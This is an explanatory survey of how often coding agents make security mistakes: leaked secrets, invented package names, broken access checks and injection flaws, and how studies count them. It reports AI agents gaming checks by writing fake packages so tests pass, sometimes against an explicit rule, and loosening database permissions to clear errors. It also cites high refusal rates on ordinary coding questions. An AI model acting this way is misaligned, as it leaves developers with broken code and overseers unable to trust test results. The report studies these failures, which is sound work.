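# How often coding agents make security mistakes in real use

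## What the mistakes are and how their rates are counted

Coding agents are AI systems that write software. They read and edit a project's files, run commands and save the result, with little step-by-step direction from a person. Like human programmers, they make security mistakes. They sometimes save a password or key along with the code, name software packages that do not exist, leave out or loosen the checks on who may see what, or write code that an attacker can exploit. Many researchers have measured how often this happens, but their figures are hard to compare because some count flaws in answers to test tasks, others in saved changes to real projects, and others in finished applications.

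### Assistants, agents and vibe coding

The first AI coding tools in wide use were coding assistants, which suggest code that a person accepts, edits or rejects. GitHub, the most common platform for storing and sharing code, has offered its assistant Copilot since 2021. Coding agents followed, most of them in 2025. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model running in a loop. The model receives a task, and its answer may include a request to use a tool, such as opening a file or running the tests. The harness, the software around the model, carries out the request (in some set-ups only after the user agrees) and adds the result to the conversation. The model then receives the longer conversation, and the loop continues until an answer marks the task as finished. A person checks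 each suggestion from an assistant, but may check an agent's work only at the end, or not at all.

Vibe coding means building software by describing it to an agent that writes nearly all the code. Studies set different cut-offs for "nearly all". *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) sets it at 99% of the lines that end up in the project. Its dataset contains almost 18,000 working sessions from more than 700 public projects whose developers had agreed to log them. Agents wrote 55.3% of the saved lines on average, and 41.1% of the sessions counted as vibe coding. That share rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in the months before September. These figures are probably higher than in ordinary practice, because the developers are early adopters of a new logging tool and about 16% of the sessions come from the toolmaker's own project.

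Agents also propose a growing share of the changes across GitHub, where developers usually submit a change as a pull request, which others can review before it becomes part of the project. Agents opened 110 million pull requests in September 2026, according to GitHub's yearly report, *Octoverse* (2026). *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that this was more than 40% of the total, up from 17% in March. *GitHub Universe* (Constantin, 2026) adds that developers sent code to the platform 17.9 billion times in the year, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined.

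In *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) looked in April 2026 at nearly 13,000 projects that were at most about seven months old. They estimate that 72–76% had used agents, against 26–33% of older projects. They sampled only projects with at least 100 commits and 5,000 lines, and warn that this may favour agent users, who reach those thresholds sooner. The evidence from inside companies is less complete. Google said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code, subject to engineers' approval, but EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) notes that nobody has measured the share for the industry as a whole.

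### The four mistakes

A committed secret is a credential, such as a password, an access token or an API key (a code that lets one program use another's services), inside a commit, which is one saved set of changes in a project's version history. For example, an agent connecting a web shop to a payment service might write the shop's live key into the code it commits instead of having the code read the key from a protected setting. Anyone who can read the project can then use the key, even if the line is later deleted, because the history keeps the old version. An invented key in a test file is a borderline case. It gives no access to anything, but it has the length and prefix of a real key, so a scanner that searches for those patterns will report it.

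Most programs rely on packages, which are ready-made pieces of code that developers download from public registries. A package is unsafe if it is malicious or if the chosen version has a known vulnerability, meaning a flaw that an attacker can use. AI tools have added another risk, the hallucinated package, which is a name that a model produces although no such package existed in the public registry at that moment. For example, an agent might write a command to install a plausible-sounding date converter that nobody has ever published. The command fails at first, but an attacker can register the invented name and wait for someone to install it, which is called slopsquatting. An older attack, typosquatting, relies on people mistyping the names of real packages. A researcher who checks the public registry will also count a name as hallucinated if it exists only in a company's private registry,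 even though it works for the company's own staff.

The third mistake, broken access control, is a missing or faulty check on who may see or change something. For example, a clinic's booking site might show appointment 1041 at a web address ending in that number. If the site checks that visitors have logged in but not that the appointment is theirs, any logged-in visitor can change the number to 1042 and read a stranger's record. An agent can also loosen an existing check, for instance by opening a database table to everyone to get rid of a "permission denied" error. An open table is not always a mistake, since everyone should be able to read a table of published blog posts, and the code alone may not show whether a table should be public.

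Everything else falls under other vulnerable code. Baumann and colleagues give an example of command injection, in which an agent wrote a Python script that inserts a variable called "target" into a command and passes the result to the operating system. Whoever controls that variable can append a command of their own, such as one that deletes the user's files. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) describes a call of the same risky type that Copilot wrote for a project called hysteria2, but with a fixed text that stops one particular service. No outside input reaches the call, so nothing can be injected. Liu and colleagues still count it as "security debt" because a later change could let outside input in, though another team could reasonably leave it out.

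The four categories overlap. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard catalogue of types of software weakness, lists credentials written into code and missing permission checks as well as injection. A study that uses the CWE to count "vulnerabilities" may therefore already include some secrets and access flaws, and adding its rate to separate rates for those would count them twice.

### From generated to exploited

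Another case from Liu and colleagues shows that a flaw could be counted at many different points. In Data Formulator, an open-source program from Microsoft, Copilot added a function that looks up data in a database by pasting a table name supplied by the user into a query. An attacker could enter code in SQL, the language of database queries, instead of a name and read data that the function should never return. This kind of attack is called SQL injection.

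Copilot introduced the flaw when it generated the line. Researchers who give models set tasks and inspect the answers count flaws at this point. Someone then had to keep the line, and users discard much of what agents write. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues logged, only 59.4% of agent-written code made it into a commit. The Data Formulator line was committed, and anyone searching the project's history could then find it.

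In many projects, a commit then waits in a pull request until a reviewer merges it into the main version, and the review is another chance to catch the error. The merged code may then be deployed, which means it runs somewhere other people can reach. Plenty of merged code is never deployed, or runs only on its author's laptop. Somebody may later find the flaw, and if it is in a released product, it may receive a CVE, a public, numbered record of a specific vulnerability. Finally, an attacker may exploit the flaw, with or without the owner noticing.

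Liu and colleagues could identify the commit that added the line and another, several weeks later, in which the maintainer rewrote that part of the program and the flaw disappeared. A commit history cannot show whether anyone attacked an installation between the two commits.

Each study counts flaws at one of these stages, and its rate applies only to that stage. Some flaws drop out from one stage to the next, but the final counts also depend on how many people look for flaws. A short list of CVEs could therefore mean either that the code is safe or that no one has examined it.

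The mistakes also start to do harm at different points. A slopsquatted package can run the attacker's code on the developer's machine during installation, before any commit. A secret is exposed as soon as its commit reaches a public project, even if the program never runs. A missing access check on a website does no harm until the site is live. Counting commits therefore comes close to measuring exposure for secrets, but estimating exposure from missing access checks also requires looking at deployed applications.

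### Units of counting

Researchers also use different denominators. Suppose a developer has an agent build a booking site in 20 tasks. The work produces 50 commits and 10,000 lines of code, and the agent mentions packages 100 times. It makes five mistakes: one live key, one missing access check, two injection flaws in the same commit, and one hallucinated package, which it mentions twice in one commit. The mistakes are in four commits, each from a different task.

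| Unit | What the researcher counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Task | 4 of 20 tasks led to a mistake | 20% |
| Package mention | 2 of 100 mentions name a package that does not exist | 2% |
| Commit | 4 of 50 commits contain a mistake | 8% |
| 1,000 lines | 5 mistakes in 10,000 lines | 0.5 per 1,000 lines |
| Application | 1 of 1 applications contains a mistake | 100% |

All five figures are correct, but small counting decisions can change them further. For example, if the 100 mentions cover only 25 different packages, the hallucination rate per distinct name is 4%, twice the rate per mention.

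Rates per application are high because one flaw anywhere is enough to count the whole application as flawed, and larger applications are more likely to have one. Size also distorts comparisons between people and agents. In the older projects that Robbes and colleagues examined, the median AI-assisted commit added 30 lines and the median commit classed as human added 10. Even if agents and people made the same number of mistakes per line, the agents' commits would contain a mistake more often. A rate per 1,000 lines avoids this problem, but it makes agents that write long-winded code look safer because their flaws are spread over more lines.

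### Three ways of detecting flaws

Static analysis is the automatic inspection of code without running it. Semgrep, a tool that several research teams use, compares source code with a large collection of risky patterns and reports each match as a finding. It takes little enough computing to run on hundreds of thousands of commits. Its findings include many false alarms, because a pattern cannot always show whether outside input reaches the risky line or whether a check elsewhere makes it safe. For example, the hysteria2 call and Baumann and colleagues' script use the same risky option, but only the script pastes in a variable. Some findings have little to do with attackers. Liu and colleagues describe one security issue in which a web request has no time limit, which may leave a program hanging but gives nobody access to anything. Static analysis is also weak at detecting missing safeguards.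 It has no general way to determine that an appointment should be visible only to the patient who booked it.

To find out which flaws a commit added, researchers scan the project before and after it and compare the findings. Liu and colleagues count a new finding only if it is on a line the commit changed, whereas Baumann and colleagues count any new finding in a file the commit changed. The second rule can catch a flaw that the change creates elsewhere in the same file, but it may also count a few that have little to do with the change.

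Security tests run the code instead. The tester starts the booking site, logs in as one patient and requests another patient's appointment. If the record appears, there is little doubt that the flaw is real, so these tests are much less prone to false alarms than pattern matching. They can still overstate the danger when the live site has a protection, such as a firewall, that the test set-up lacks. A larger problem is that they miss any attack the tester didn't think to include. A site that crashes on every request would also pass because it leaks nothing, so a careful study also checks that the program does its job.

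The third method is expert validation, in which people who know the field read the code or the findings and decide which flaws are real. They can take into account what the program is for, as with the table of blog posts. However, they are slow, so they usually review only a sample, and they do not always agree. In Liu and colleagues' study, two authors judged 99 findings independently and then resolved their disagreements. This kind of check estimates how many of a tool's alarms are false. It cannot show what the tool missed, because the sample includes only flaws the tool reported. To find missed flaws, someone has to read code that the tool passed as clean.

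### Attribution markers

In a controlled test, researchers choose the tasks and judge the output, so they know who wrote the code. A field study looks at what people produced for their own purposes, so researchers have to work out who wrote the code from attribution markers, which are traces in a commit that show an AI tool took part. Liu and colleagues used four: the account that sent the code, the author's name, the author's email address, and a line in the commit message that begins "Co-authored-by" and names the tool. The spelling of that line varies from agent to agent, so *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) searched for it ignoring capitalization. Other traces include instruction files written for an agent, such as CLAUDE.md, and pull requests from branches whose names begin with "codex/".

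A marker is good evidence that an agent was involved, but not of how much it wrote, since a person may have edited the code before saving it. The absence of a marker proves very little. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, signs its commits by default, but users can switch this off, and some projects' instruction files tell agents not to sign. Robbes and colleagues report that over 40% of projects with some trace of an agent had none in their commits. On 1 December 2026 the tracker Amplifying (2026) found a visible agent marker on 17.8% of 1,990 recent public pull requests, less than half the share that GitHub had reported for September. The two counts may not cover the same projects, but unmarked use probably explains part of the gap.

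Agent code that isn't marked as such ends up in the human comparison group. In the newer projects that Robbes and colleagues studied, the median commit counted as human added 29 lines, nearly three times as many as in the older projects. They consider such a jump in human output implausible and suspect that agents wrote many of these commits. If so, comparing marked with unmarked commits partly compares agents with agents, which makes any real difference between agents and people look smaller than it is. Liu and colleagues decided against using a human comparison group for this reason.

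## Secrets committed to repositories

A developer may paste a key into the conversation so the agent can test a connection, and the agent may then write the key into a source file and commit it. Or the developer may have typed the key into the file earlier, and the agent only commits it with the other changes. The commit can look the same in both cases.

Developers usually avoid committing keys by keeping them in a separate environment file, often named .env, which the program reads when it starts. Because the file sits in the project folder, they must also list it in .gitignore, which tells the version-control program Git what to leave out of commits. Otherwise, a command that commits the whole folder includes the keys. An agent might also save a copy as .env.backup before editing the original, and a rule that names only .env does not cover the copy.

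Coding agents also have their own files, which can contain secrets. Many agents connect to databases, search engines and other tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard released in November 2024, and their configuration files often contain the keys to those tools. Claude Code also stores commands that the user has approved. *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes how, when a user answers "Yes, and don't ask again" to a command containing a database password, Claude Code saves the entire command, including the password, in a file in the project folder.

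Screenshots can also leak secrets. Developers often have agents attach screenshots to a proposed change, and some agents put them on public pages. Glow's *PixelLeak* reports more than 13,000 internal images exposed this way, from over 300 organizations. Some showed secrets that a text-only scanner would miss.

### How scanners find secrets

Many services issue keys with a fixed prefix and length, which scanners can recognize with few false alarms. But a database password can be any string, so scanners look for randomness and for nearby clues, such as a variable named "password". They also discard obvious fakes, such as the sample key in Amazon's documentation, which has the prefix and length of a real key but ends in "EXAMPLE". GitHub's *Finding leaked passwords with AI* explains that GitHub has used a language model to assess the context of possible passwords since October 2024.

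A scanner can check whether a credential still works by trying it on the service that issued it. Truffle Security, which makes scanners, ran this check in July 2026 on credentials from a year-old snapshot of 224 million public repositories. Its report, *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026), says that 543,699 credentials still worked and that half of those had been public for more than two years.

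A failed check doesn't prove that a leak was harmless, since the key may have worked on the day it leaked. Many secrets can't be checked automatically. A working key can also be harmless, because some keys are meant to be public. A Google Maps key belongs in a web page, but it has the same prefix as a key for Google's Gemini models, and a thief can use a Gemini key at the owner's expense.

GitHub also uses pattern matching to prevent leaks. Since February 2024, it has by default blocked developers from uploading recognized secrets to public repositories, unless they override the block. Truffle Security found that this roughly halved the leak rate for the types of key the block covers. However, 51.8% of the working credentials were of types that GitHub does not block, including the Google keys.

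The total number of leaked secrets depends heavily on who counts them. GitHub found 39 million secret leaks in 2024. GitGuardian, which sells secret detection, counted 23.8 million in public commits that year (*The State of Secrets Sprawl 2025*, 2025). It later improved its filter for false alarms and revised the total to about 21 million, according to SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* (2026). *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) cautions that GitGuardian's count is a vendor's measurement and not a census.

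### A twofold leak rate

The most widely quoted figure on agents and secrets comes from GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (March 2026). The company found 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits from 2025, 34% more than in 2024. Commits grew by 43% to 1.94 billion, so secrets per commit fell by about 6%.

GitGuardian reports that 3.2% of Claude Code's commits leaked a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. It identified Claude Code's commits by the co-author line in the commit message. Claude Code's rate peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, about 2.4 times the rate for commits that GitGuardian classed as human. By December it had fallen to 13, roughly the human rate. The number of Claude Code commits rose from 22 in January to 2.16 million in December.

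These figures are not quite consistent. Dividing 28.65 million secrets by 1.94 billion commits gives 1.5 per 100, so the percentages are probably secrets per 100 commits, although GitGuardian describes them as the share of commits with a secret. A commit with ten keys would count ten times. The yearly figure for Claude Code also looks too high, because it exceeds the highest monthly rate, 3.1 per 100 in August. More than a quarter of the year's Claude Code commits date from December, when the rate was 1.3, so even if every other month had matched August, the average would be about 2.6, less than twice the figure for all commits. The yearly and monthly series may use different counting rules.

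A year earlier, GitGuardian made a similar comparison for Copilot. In a sample of about 20,000 repositories where Copilot was active, over 1,200 (6.4%) leaked at least one secret, a rate about 40% higher than the 4.6% for all public repositories. The difference may partly reflect where people use Copilot. They are more likely to use it in busy repositories, and large, busy repositories have more chances to leak a secret, whoever writes the code.

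GitGuardian found that projects with a secrets manager, a program that stores keys outside the code, also leaked secrets more often than average, at 5.1%. The company called the numbers "not directly comparable" because such projects are more likely to handle secrets at all. The same could be true of projects that use Copilot.

### What else could double the rate

OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, soon turned the Claude Code figure into a causal claim that AI tools double the leak rate. GitGuardian itself warns that the gap "should not be read as a simple tool failure", because developers decide what to accept and publish, and can ignore a warning or tell the agent to include a key. The company benefits from concern about leaks, whether people or agents cause them.

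The word "surge" in the OECD's title has little support either. Commits marked as Claude Code's made up 0.4% of the commits that GitGuardian scanned and 0.9% of the leaks, or about 260,000 secrets. The total number of leaked secrets across all commits rose by about 7 million.

Because longer commits raise any rate per commit, size alone could produce a ratio of two. From April 2025, Claude Code's commits had on average about twice as many lines as other commits. Suppose that people and agents are equally careless and leak one secret for every 5,000 lines they add, but that the agents' commits are twice as long:

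| | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Lines added per commit | 75 | 150 |
| Lines added in total | 75,000 | 150,000 |
| Secrets leaked | 15 | 30 |
| Secrets per 100 commits | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Secrets per 1,000 lines | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Real leaks probably don't rise in proportion to the length of a change, since even a three-line change can contain a key, while two thousand lines of page layout need none. Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala (2026), in *Trust but Verify?*, found a risky pattern of some kind in 38.9% of the agents' pull requests they studied and in 53.6% of those with 1,000 lines or more. Risk rose with size, but much less than proportionally, so size probably explains part of the gap but may not explain all of it.

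GitGuardian reports that by the end of the year, the leak rates of Claude Code and of people had converged and their commits had become similar in length, though elsewhere it describes Claude Code's commits as still larger. It links the fall in leaks to the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September, or to changes in how people worked with the agent. The rate was already falling before that release, so the model cannot be the whole explanation.

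The users changed as well. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) traced 7.8 million marked commits from Claude Code's first 13 months to 185,517 people, fewer than 1% of the 22.8 million developers GitGuardian counts as active on public GitHub. Such a small group may differ from other developers, for example in experience. GitGuardian suggests that people without formal training, who can now build applications with AI, know less about security and may ignore the agent's warnings. It did not measure the experience of Claude Code's users, but it reports that 54% of all active developers on public GitHub made their first commit in 2025.

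Whether an agent caused a leak is harder to judge when the developer is a beginner. A beginner might publish a key in an application they could not have built without an agent. The agent may have handled the key no worse than a person would have, but the leak would not have happened without the agent. Comparing the same developers with and without an agent on similar tasks would show how well agents handle keys, but it would miss leaks from projects that exist only because of agents.

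The kind of project also affects how often commits leak secrets. A new application needs keys for its database, its payments and perhaps a language model, but GitGuardian's figure for all commits includes plenty of work that needs no keys, such as correcting spelling in a manual. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) found that projects tend to adopt agents either at the very start or after years of development. Projects in the first group are using agents at the stage when developers connect most outside services.

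Many of those services are new. GitGuardian found 1.28 million leaked keys for AI services in 2025, 81% more than the year before, including 113,000 for the Chinese model provider DeepSeek. GitHub takes time to add new providers to its blocking list, so their keys get through more easily. If people use Claude Code mainly to build AI products, its commits will contain more of these keys. But these keys could explain the whole excess only if Claude Code's commits, 0.4% of the total, held about 11% of all leaked AI-service keys, which seems high. GitGuardian does not break down the Claude Code leaks by type of key.

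If AI-assisted code does leak more secrets, unmarked AI commits in the comparison group make the difference look smaller than it is. In data up to December 2024, Khosravani and Mockus found Copilot's configuration file in 92,276 projects but traces of Copilot in fewer than 0.5% of commits, and no commit traces of two other AI coding tools, Cursor and Windsurf. OpenAI's agent Codex also hardly appears in commit data, although it opens more pull requests than any other agent in their comparison dataset, and the rate for Claude Code is weak evidence of the rate for Codex.

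### Who put the secret there

Sakib and colleagues come closest to measuring how often coding agents commit secrets. They examined the lines added to high-risk files, such as build settings and shell scripts, in 4,022 pull requests by agents including Copilot, Claude Code and Codex. Two language models flagged 294 possible secrets, and the researchers judged 74 of them to be genuine. Agents had introduced 24 of these and people the other 50.

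That is 0.6 agent-introduced secrets per 100 pull requests. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers left out ordinary source files and the two models missed about a quarter of the risky patterns in a hand-checked sample. The figures also show that a secret in an agent's pull request often comes from a person. GitGuardian's method would attribute a leak to Claude Code whenever the commit carries Claude Code's co-author line, even if the developer typed the key. The figures don't show that people are more careless than agents, since that would depend on how much of the code each had written.

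Reviewers and security tools flagged 14 of the 74 secrets. The researchers count the other 60 as missed but label them "silently removed" in one chart, so somebody may have noticed a few and deleted them without comment. One developer interviewed for *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) considered keys in the code a clear sign of insecure work, but easy to overlook when reviewing AI output quickly.

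### Secrets in the agents' own files

The agent's tooling is more to blame for secrets in configuration files. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP-related files on public GitHub in 2025, and 2,117 of them (8.8%) worked when the company checked. It partly blames the setup guides for popular MCP tools, many of which include instructions to put the key directly in the file. A developer who follows these instructions and then commits the folder leaks a key even if the agent has written no code. GitGuardian does not report how many files it searched, so we can't calculate a rate to compare with the one for commits.

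In November 2026 the security company Apiiro examined 104,185 public copies of the file in which Claude Code saves approved commands. According to IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026), 1,122 of them (1.1%) contained a total of 1,379 secrets. (InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) mistakenly gives 1,122 as the number of secrets.) Apiiro also searched project histories, shared settings and saved conversations with agents, which brought the total to 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories, according to Smith's *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub* (2026). Apiiro did not test whether any of the secrets worked.

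Cornelißen writes that the risk grows with use because every "don't ask again" adds another command to the file, and that Apiiro found a secret in one in ten of the files larger than 8 kilobytes but in fewer than one in 500 of those under 500 bytes. Apiiro reproduced the problem with recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5, which points to the harness as the cause. Of the 16 coding agents it examined, only Claude Code saved these full commands by default. A change to the harness might therefore fix the problem, but a more careful model would not be enough. After the findings came out, Anthropic's head of Claude Code said the company was considering a function to remove secrets from the saved commands, according to IT Post.

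Ordinary scanners are less reliable for some newer files, such as skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that extend what an agent can do. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) examines these packages. A skill may mention a password in an English sentence, or print it on the screen, which adds it to the text the model receives. Detectors built to find keys in program code do not cover these routes.

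### Few controlled tests

A controlled test could separate the agent's mistakes from its users' mistakes, but hardly any such tests exist for secrets. The early research studied Copilot as a coding assistant. GitGuardian describes an experiment in which researchers took files with a leaked key from GitHub, removed the key and asked Copilot to fill the gap. They obtained 2,702 realistic keys from 900 prompts, and at least 200 of those keys also appeared on GitHub. The prompts were designed to draw out keys that the model had memorized, so the result cannot show how often Copilot would write one in normal work. Another team scanned 435 snippets that Copilot had written for real projects and found credentials written directly into the code in five of them (1.15%).

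The closest test of agents is *When Developer Aid Becomes Security Debt* (Kozak, Zilouchian Moghaddam and Sivaraman, 2025), which tested agents based on five models, including GPT-4.1 and versions of Claude, on 93 realistic software setup tasks. The agents did something insecure in 21% of runs. That figure covers insecure actions of every kind, so the rate for hard-coded credentials alone can be no higher. The models are also several generations old now. No published study appears to have run a direct test, which would give current agents a working key and a task that requires it, with and without an instruction to keep it out of the code, and then check the commits for the key.

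## Packages that do not exist and other unsafe dependencies

Researchers have studied invented package names mostly in controlled tests, unlike secrets, which they have counted mostly in real commits. Models have answered hundreds of thousands of test questions, but there is little evidence on how often anyone installs an invented package in a real project.

### Wrong names and old versions

Slopsquatting exploits package names that a model invents, whereas typosquatting exploits people's typing errors. Durnas, in *What is Slopsquatting?*, describes a 2017 typosquatting attack in which someone published a package called crossenv on npm, the main JavaScript registry, to catch developers who mistyped cross-env. npm now rejects new names that are too similar to existing ones, but this rule is less useful against slopsquatting because an invented name may not resemble any single real one. A model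 may join two names, as in express-mongoose, or use a name from another programming language. Durnas reports that 8.7% of invented Python names were the names of real JavaScript packages.

An agent can also choose the right package but specify an old version with known flaws, even though the maintainers have usually published a fix. Checking that the package exists does not catch this mistake. The danger comes later than with a slopsquatted package, because an attacker has to find the finished program and exploit the flaw.

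### How often models invent names

Joseph Spracklen and colleagues ran the first large test, published in 2025 as *We Have a Package for You!*. They had 16 models from 2023 and 2024 write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code, then checked whether the packages in them existed. On average, 5.2% of the package mentions from commercial models referred to packages that did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models, which anyone can download and run. The models invented 205,474 different names, and 81% of these names each came from only one model.

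In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) put the same questions to five newer models in April 2026. About half of the 39,969 questions come from the programming forum Stack Overflow, and language models wrote the rest. Each model answered each question once, without tools. Five answers were lost, leaving 199,840.

The current figures come from the paper's fourth version, published in November 2026. For that version, Churilov looked up every doubtful name in the live registries, npm and its Python counterpart PyPI. A name counted as hallucinated if two different lookups failed to find it, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart, or if somebody created the package only after the model's answer.

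| Model | Invented names, share of package mentions | Answers with an invented name | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

The share of answers is lower than the share of mentions because many answers name no package. Claude Haiku made about 30,000 mentions, fewer than one per answer, and 1,098 of them (3.63%) were invented. GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate by mentions and the lowest by answers, mainly because it declined almost a third of the questions or returned no usable code. About 3.1% of the answers it did give contained an invented name, in the middle of the range for the five models.

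These rates are close to those of the best commercial models of 2024. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate in the original study, at 3.59% of mentions. Open models have changed more, since DeepSeek V3.2 now does about as well as its commercial rivals. But it is only one strong model, and Churilov warns that smaller open models may still have rates like those of 2024. The rates describe early 2026, and companies have released stronger models since April, including Claude Opus 5.5.

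Package hallucination rates have improved among open models since the original study but little, if at all, among commercial ones. *LLM Ghostbusters* (Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues, 2026) overlooks the gain among open models when it says that rates have not improved. Rates could also fall in future, since the paper's method of retraining a model on its own mistakes cut its hallucination rate by 88% and preserved its results on standard coding tests.

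The programming language mattered more than the choice among these five models. They invented 4.4% to 6.0% of the packages they mentioned in Python, but only 1.7% to 2.9% in JavaScript. The 2024 models had a higher rate in JavaScript than in Python. Churilov suggests that models have more chances to get a name wrong in Python because its naming is less regular, and a package often has one name in the registry and another in the code.

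### Why the earlier figures were too high

Churilov's corrections lowered every model's rate of invented packages by about a fifth. The first three versions of the paper relied on lists of package names from 2025, so packages published between then and April 2026 were wrongly counted as invented.

A larger error arose because some Python packages have different names for installation and import. Programmers install the image-processing package opencv-python, for example, but write "import cv2" to use it. A check for a package called cv2 finds nothing and reports correct code as a hallucination. Of the 296 mentions that Churilov removed from Claude Haiku's total, 189 were import names like cv2, 51 were names of existing packages, and 44 were strings that no registry would accept as a name, for instance because they contained spaces. Most of the others remained uncertain.

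Djire (2026) reports in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* that earlier rates for some languages were also inflated because researchers had counted modules that come with the language as invented packages. Churilov looked for such cases and found none.

The new rates could still be too high or too low. Churilov's table of import names covers only about 1,157 common names, so some correct code probably still counts as wrong. On the other hand, the search missed several common ways of installing packages. The questions have also been public since January 2025, and models that saw them during training may do better on them than on new ones.

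### The effect of the questions

The choice of questions can change the rate far more than these corrections do. Even within Churilov's test, the models invented 4.8% to 5.4% of packages when answering the machine-written questions, depending on the set, but only 2.3% to 3.1% when answering those from Stack Overflow.

Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026) got much more extreme results in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*. They gave 189 tasks from BigCodeBench, a public set of programming exercises built around popular libraries, to six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. None of the 1,134 answers contained an invented package. They then wrote 100 prompts about obscure or made-up libraries, such as "Use the deeplog package for log anomaly detection", and 244 of the 600 answers (41%) contained a package that did not exist.

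The 41% mostly measures how readily a model accepts a name supplied by the user, rather than how often it invents one. Accepting such a name is still a risk, since a developer may half-remember it or copy it from another chatbot's answer. The zero doesn't rule out a low rate of invention, because a model that invented a package in 1% of such tasks would still have about a one in seven chance of inventing none in 189 tasks. Ordinary requests probably fall between these two sets of prompts, closer to the one about popular libraries.

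### Names that several models share

An invented package name is more useful to an attacker if many models produce it, because whoever registers it could reach users of all those models. Churilov found 104 names that all five models had invented, 88 for Python and 16 for JavaScript.

Some of these names are not available to register. Four of the JavaScript names are in a part of npm that only the Ember project can use, and PyPI prohibits some names. PyPI's security team reviewed an earlier, longer list and reported that outsiders could register 41 of the Python names on it. There is no equivalent figure for the corrected list.

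More than half of the shared names (54) are a single character away from a registered package. A malicious package under such a name could be installed because a person mistyped a package name or because a model made one up, and the name alone would not show which the attacker intended.

The shared names also come up far more often than the others. They make up fewer than 5% of the 2,282 different names the models invented, but 42% of all mentions of invented names (2,699 of 6,363).

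### Agents that can look names up

Churilov's models had to rely on memory, but an agent can search the web, query the registry, or try to install the package and read the error message.

In *Slopsquatting*, a report from the security company Trend Micro, Park compared models with and without these abilities. Park first gave a set of 100 web-development tasks to eleven models from 2024 and 2025. Each task called for the latest Python libraries and combined at least four specialized areas. Most answers contained no invented packages, but a few tasks led to several. Park then took the ten tasks with the most invented packages and ran them by hand in the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The agents invented roughly half as many names as the models alone. Cursor, which Park had given tools for searching the web and looking up current documentation, invented even fewer, though it still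 invented some.

Part of this improvement may come from how Park chose the tasks. Some of the ten probably had bad results by chance, so even the original models might have done better on a second attempt. The count also seems to include correct code. One of Park's examples treats the module opentelemetry as hallucinated, but that is the real import name of a package registered as opentelemetry-api. Agents plausibly invent fewer names, but ten tasks are too few to establish that the rate falls by half.

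Retrieving relevant information and adding it to the prompt does not always help, either. Djire tested this method with eight models and four programming languages, and it lowered the hallucination rate in 18 of the 32 combinations.

Trying to install the package is a reliable check only while nobody has registered the name. Once an attacker registers it, the command succeeds, and the agent gets no error message that would reveal the mistake. Park notes that looking a name up on PyPI has the same problem, because a malicious package appears there as a valid entry.

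Matter (2026), in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, gave agents projects that needed an unobtainable package, for example one on a private company server. In early runs the agents tried the normal install command and, when it failed, wrote a fake version of the package so that the project's tests would pass. In a later experiment, one agent wrote a fake package in all 16 runs without a rule against it and in 15 of 24 runs with such a rule. A fake package may leave the program broken, but it brings in no outside code. The attempted installation is the greater security risk, because an attacker may have registered the private package's name in the public registry. This attack, known as dependency confusion, is older than coding agents. It can work whenever an agent looks for a real private package in the public registry, so the agent does not have to hallucinate a name.

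### Dependencies in real pull requests

Two studies of real projects used the same subset of AIDev, a collection of pull requests by coding agents. The subset contains 33,596 pull requests to 2,807 projects with at least 100 GitHub stars. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), Codex opened 21,799 of these and Claude Code only 459, so the results mainly describe Codex. The data do not extend past November 2025.

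*A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2026) examined 26,760 of the pull requests, in four of the most common languages. Agents added lines that load a library in 29.5% of them, but added a new package to the project's list of dependencies in only 345 (1.3%). Most of an agent's changes to an established project therefore offer little opportunity to install an invented package. New projects offer more, because every dependency is new. A small number of pull requests that created entire projects contributed many of the 2,128 packages added in the study. Building an application from scratch with an agent is more like those few pull requests than the typical one.

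The 1.3% may also be too low. Only nine of the 7,480 JavaScript and TypeScript pull requests added a package, which is surprising because projects in these languages often use many small packages. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) found 53,277 dependency changes by agents in the same subset of AIDev. Singla and colleagues classed 45% of these as additions, about 24,000, or eleven times the number in Twist and Zhang's study. They cover more programming languages, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The two teams probably defined additions differently.

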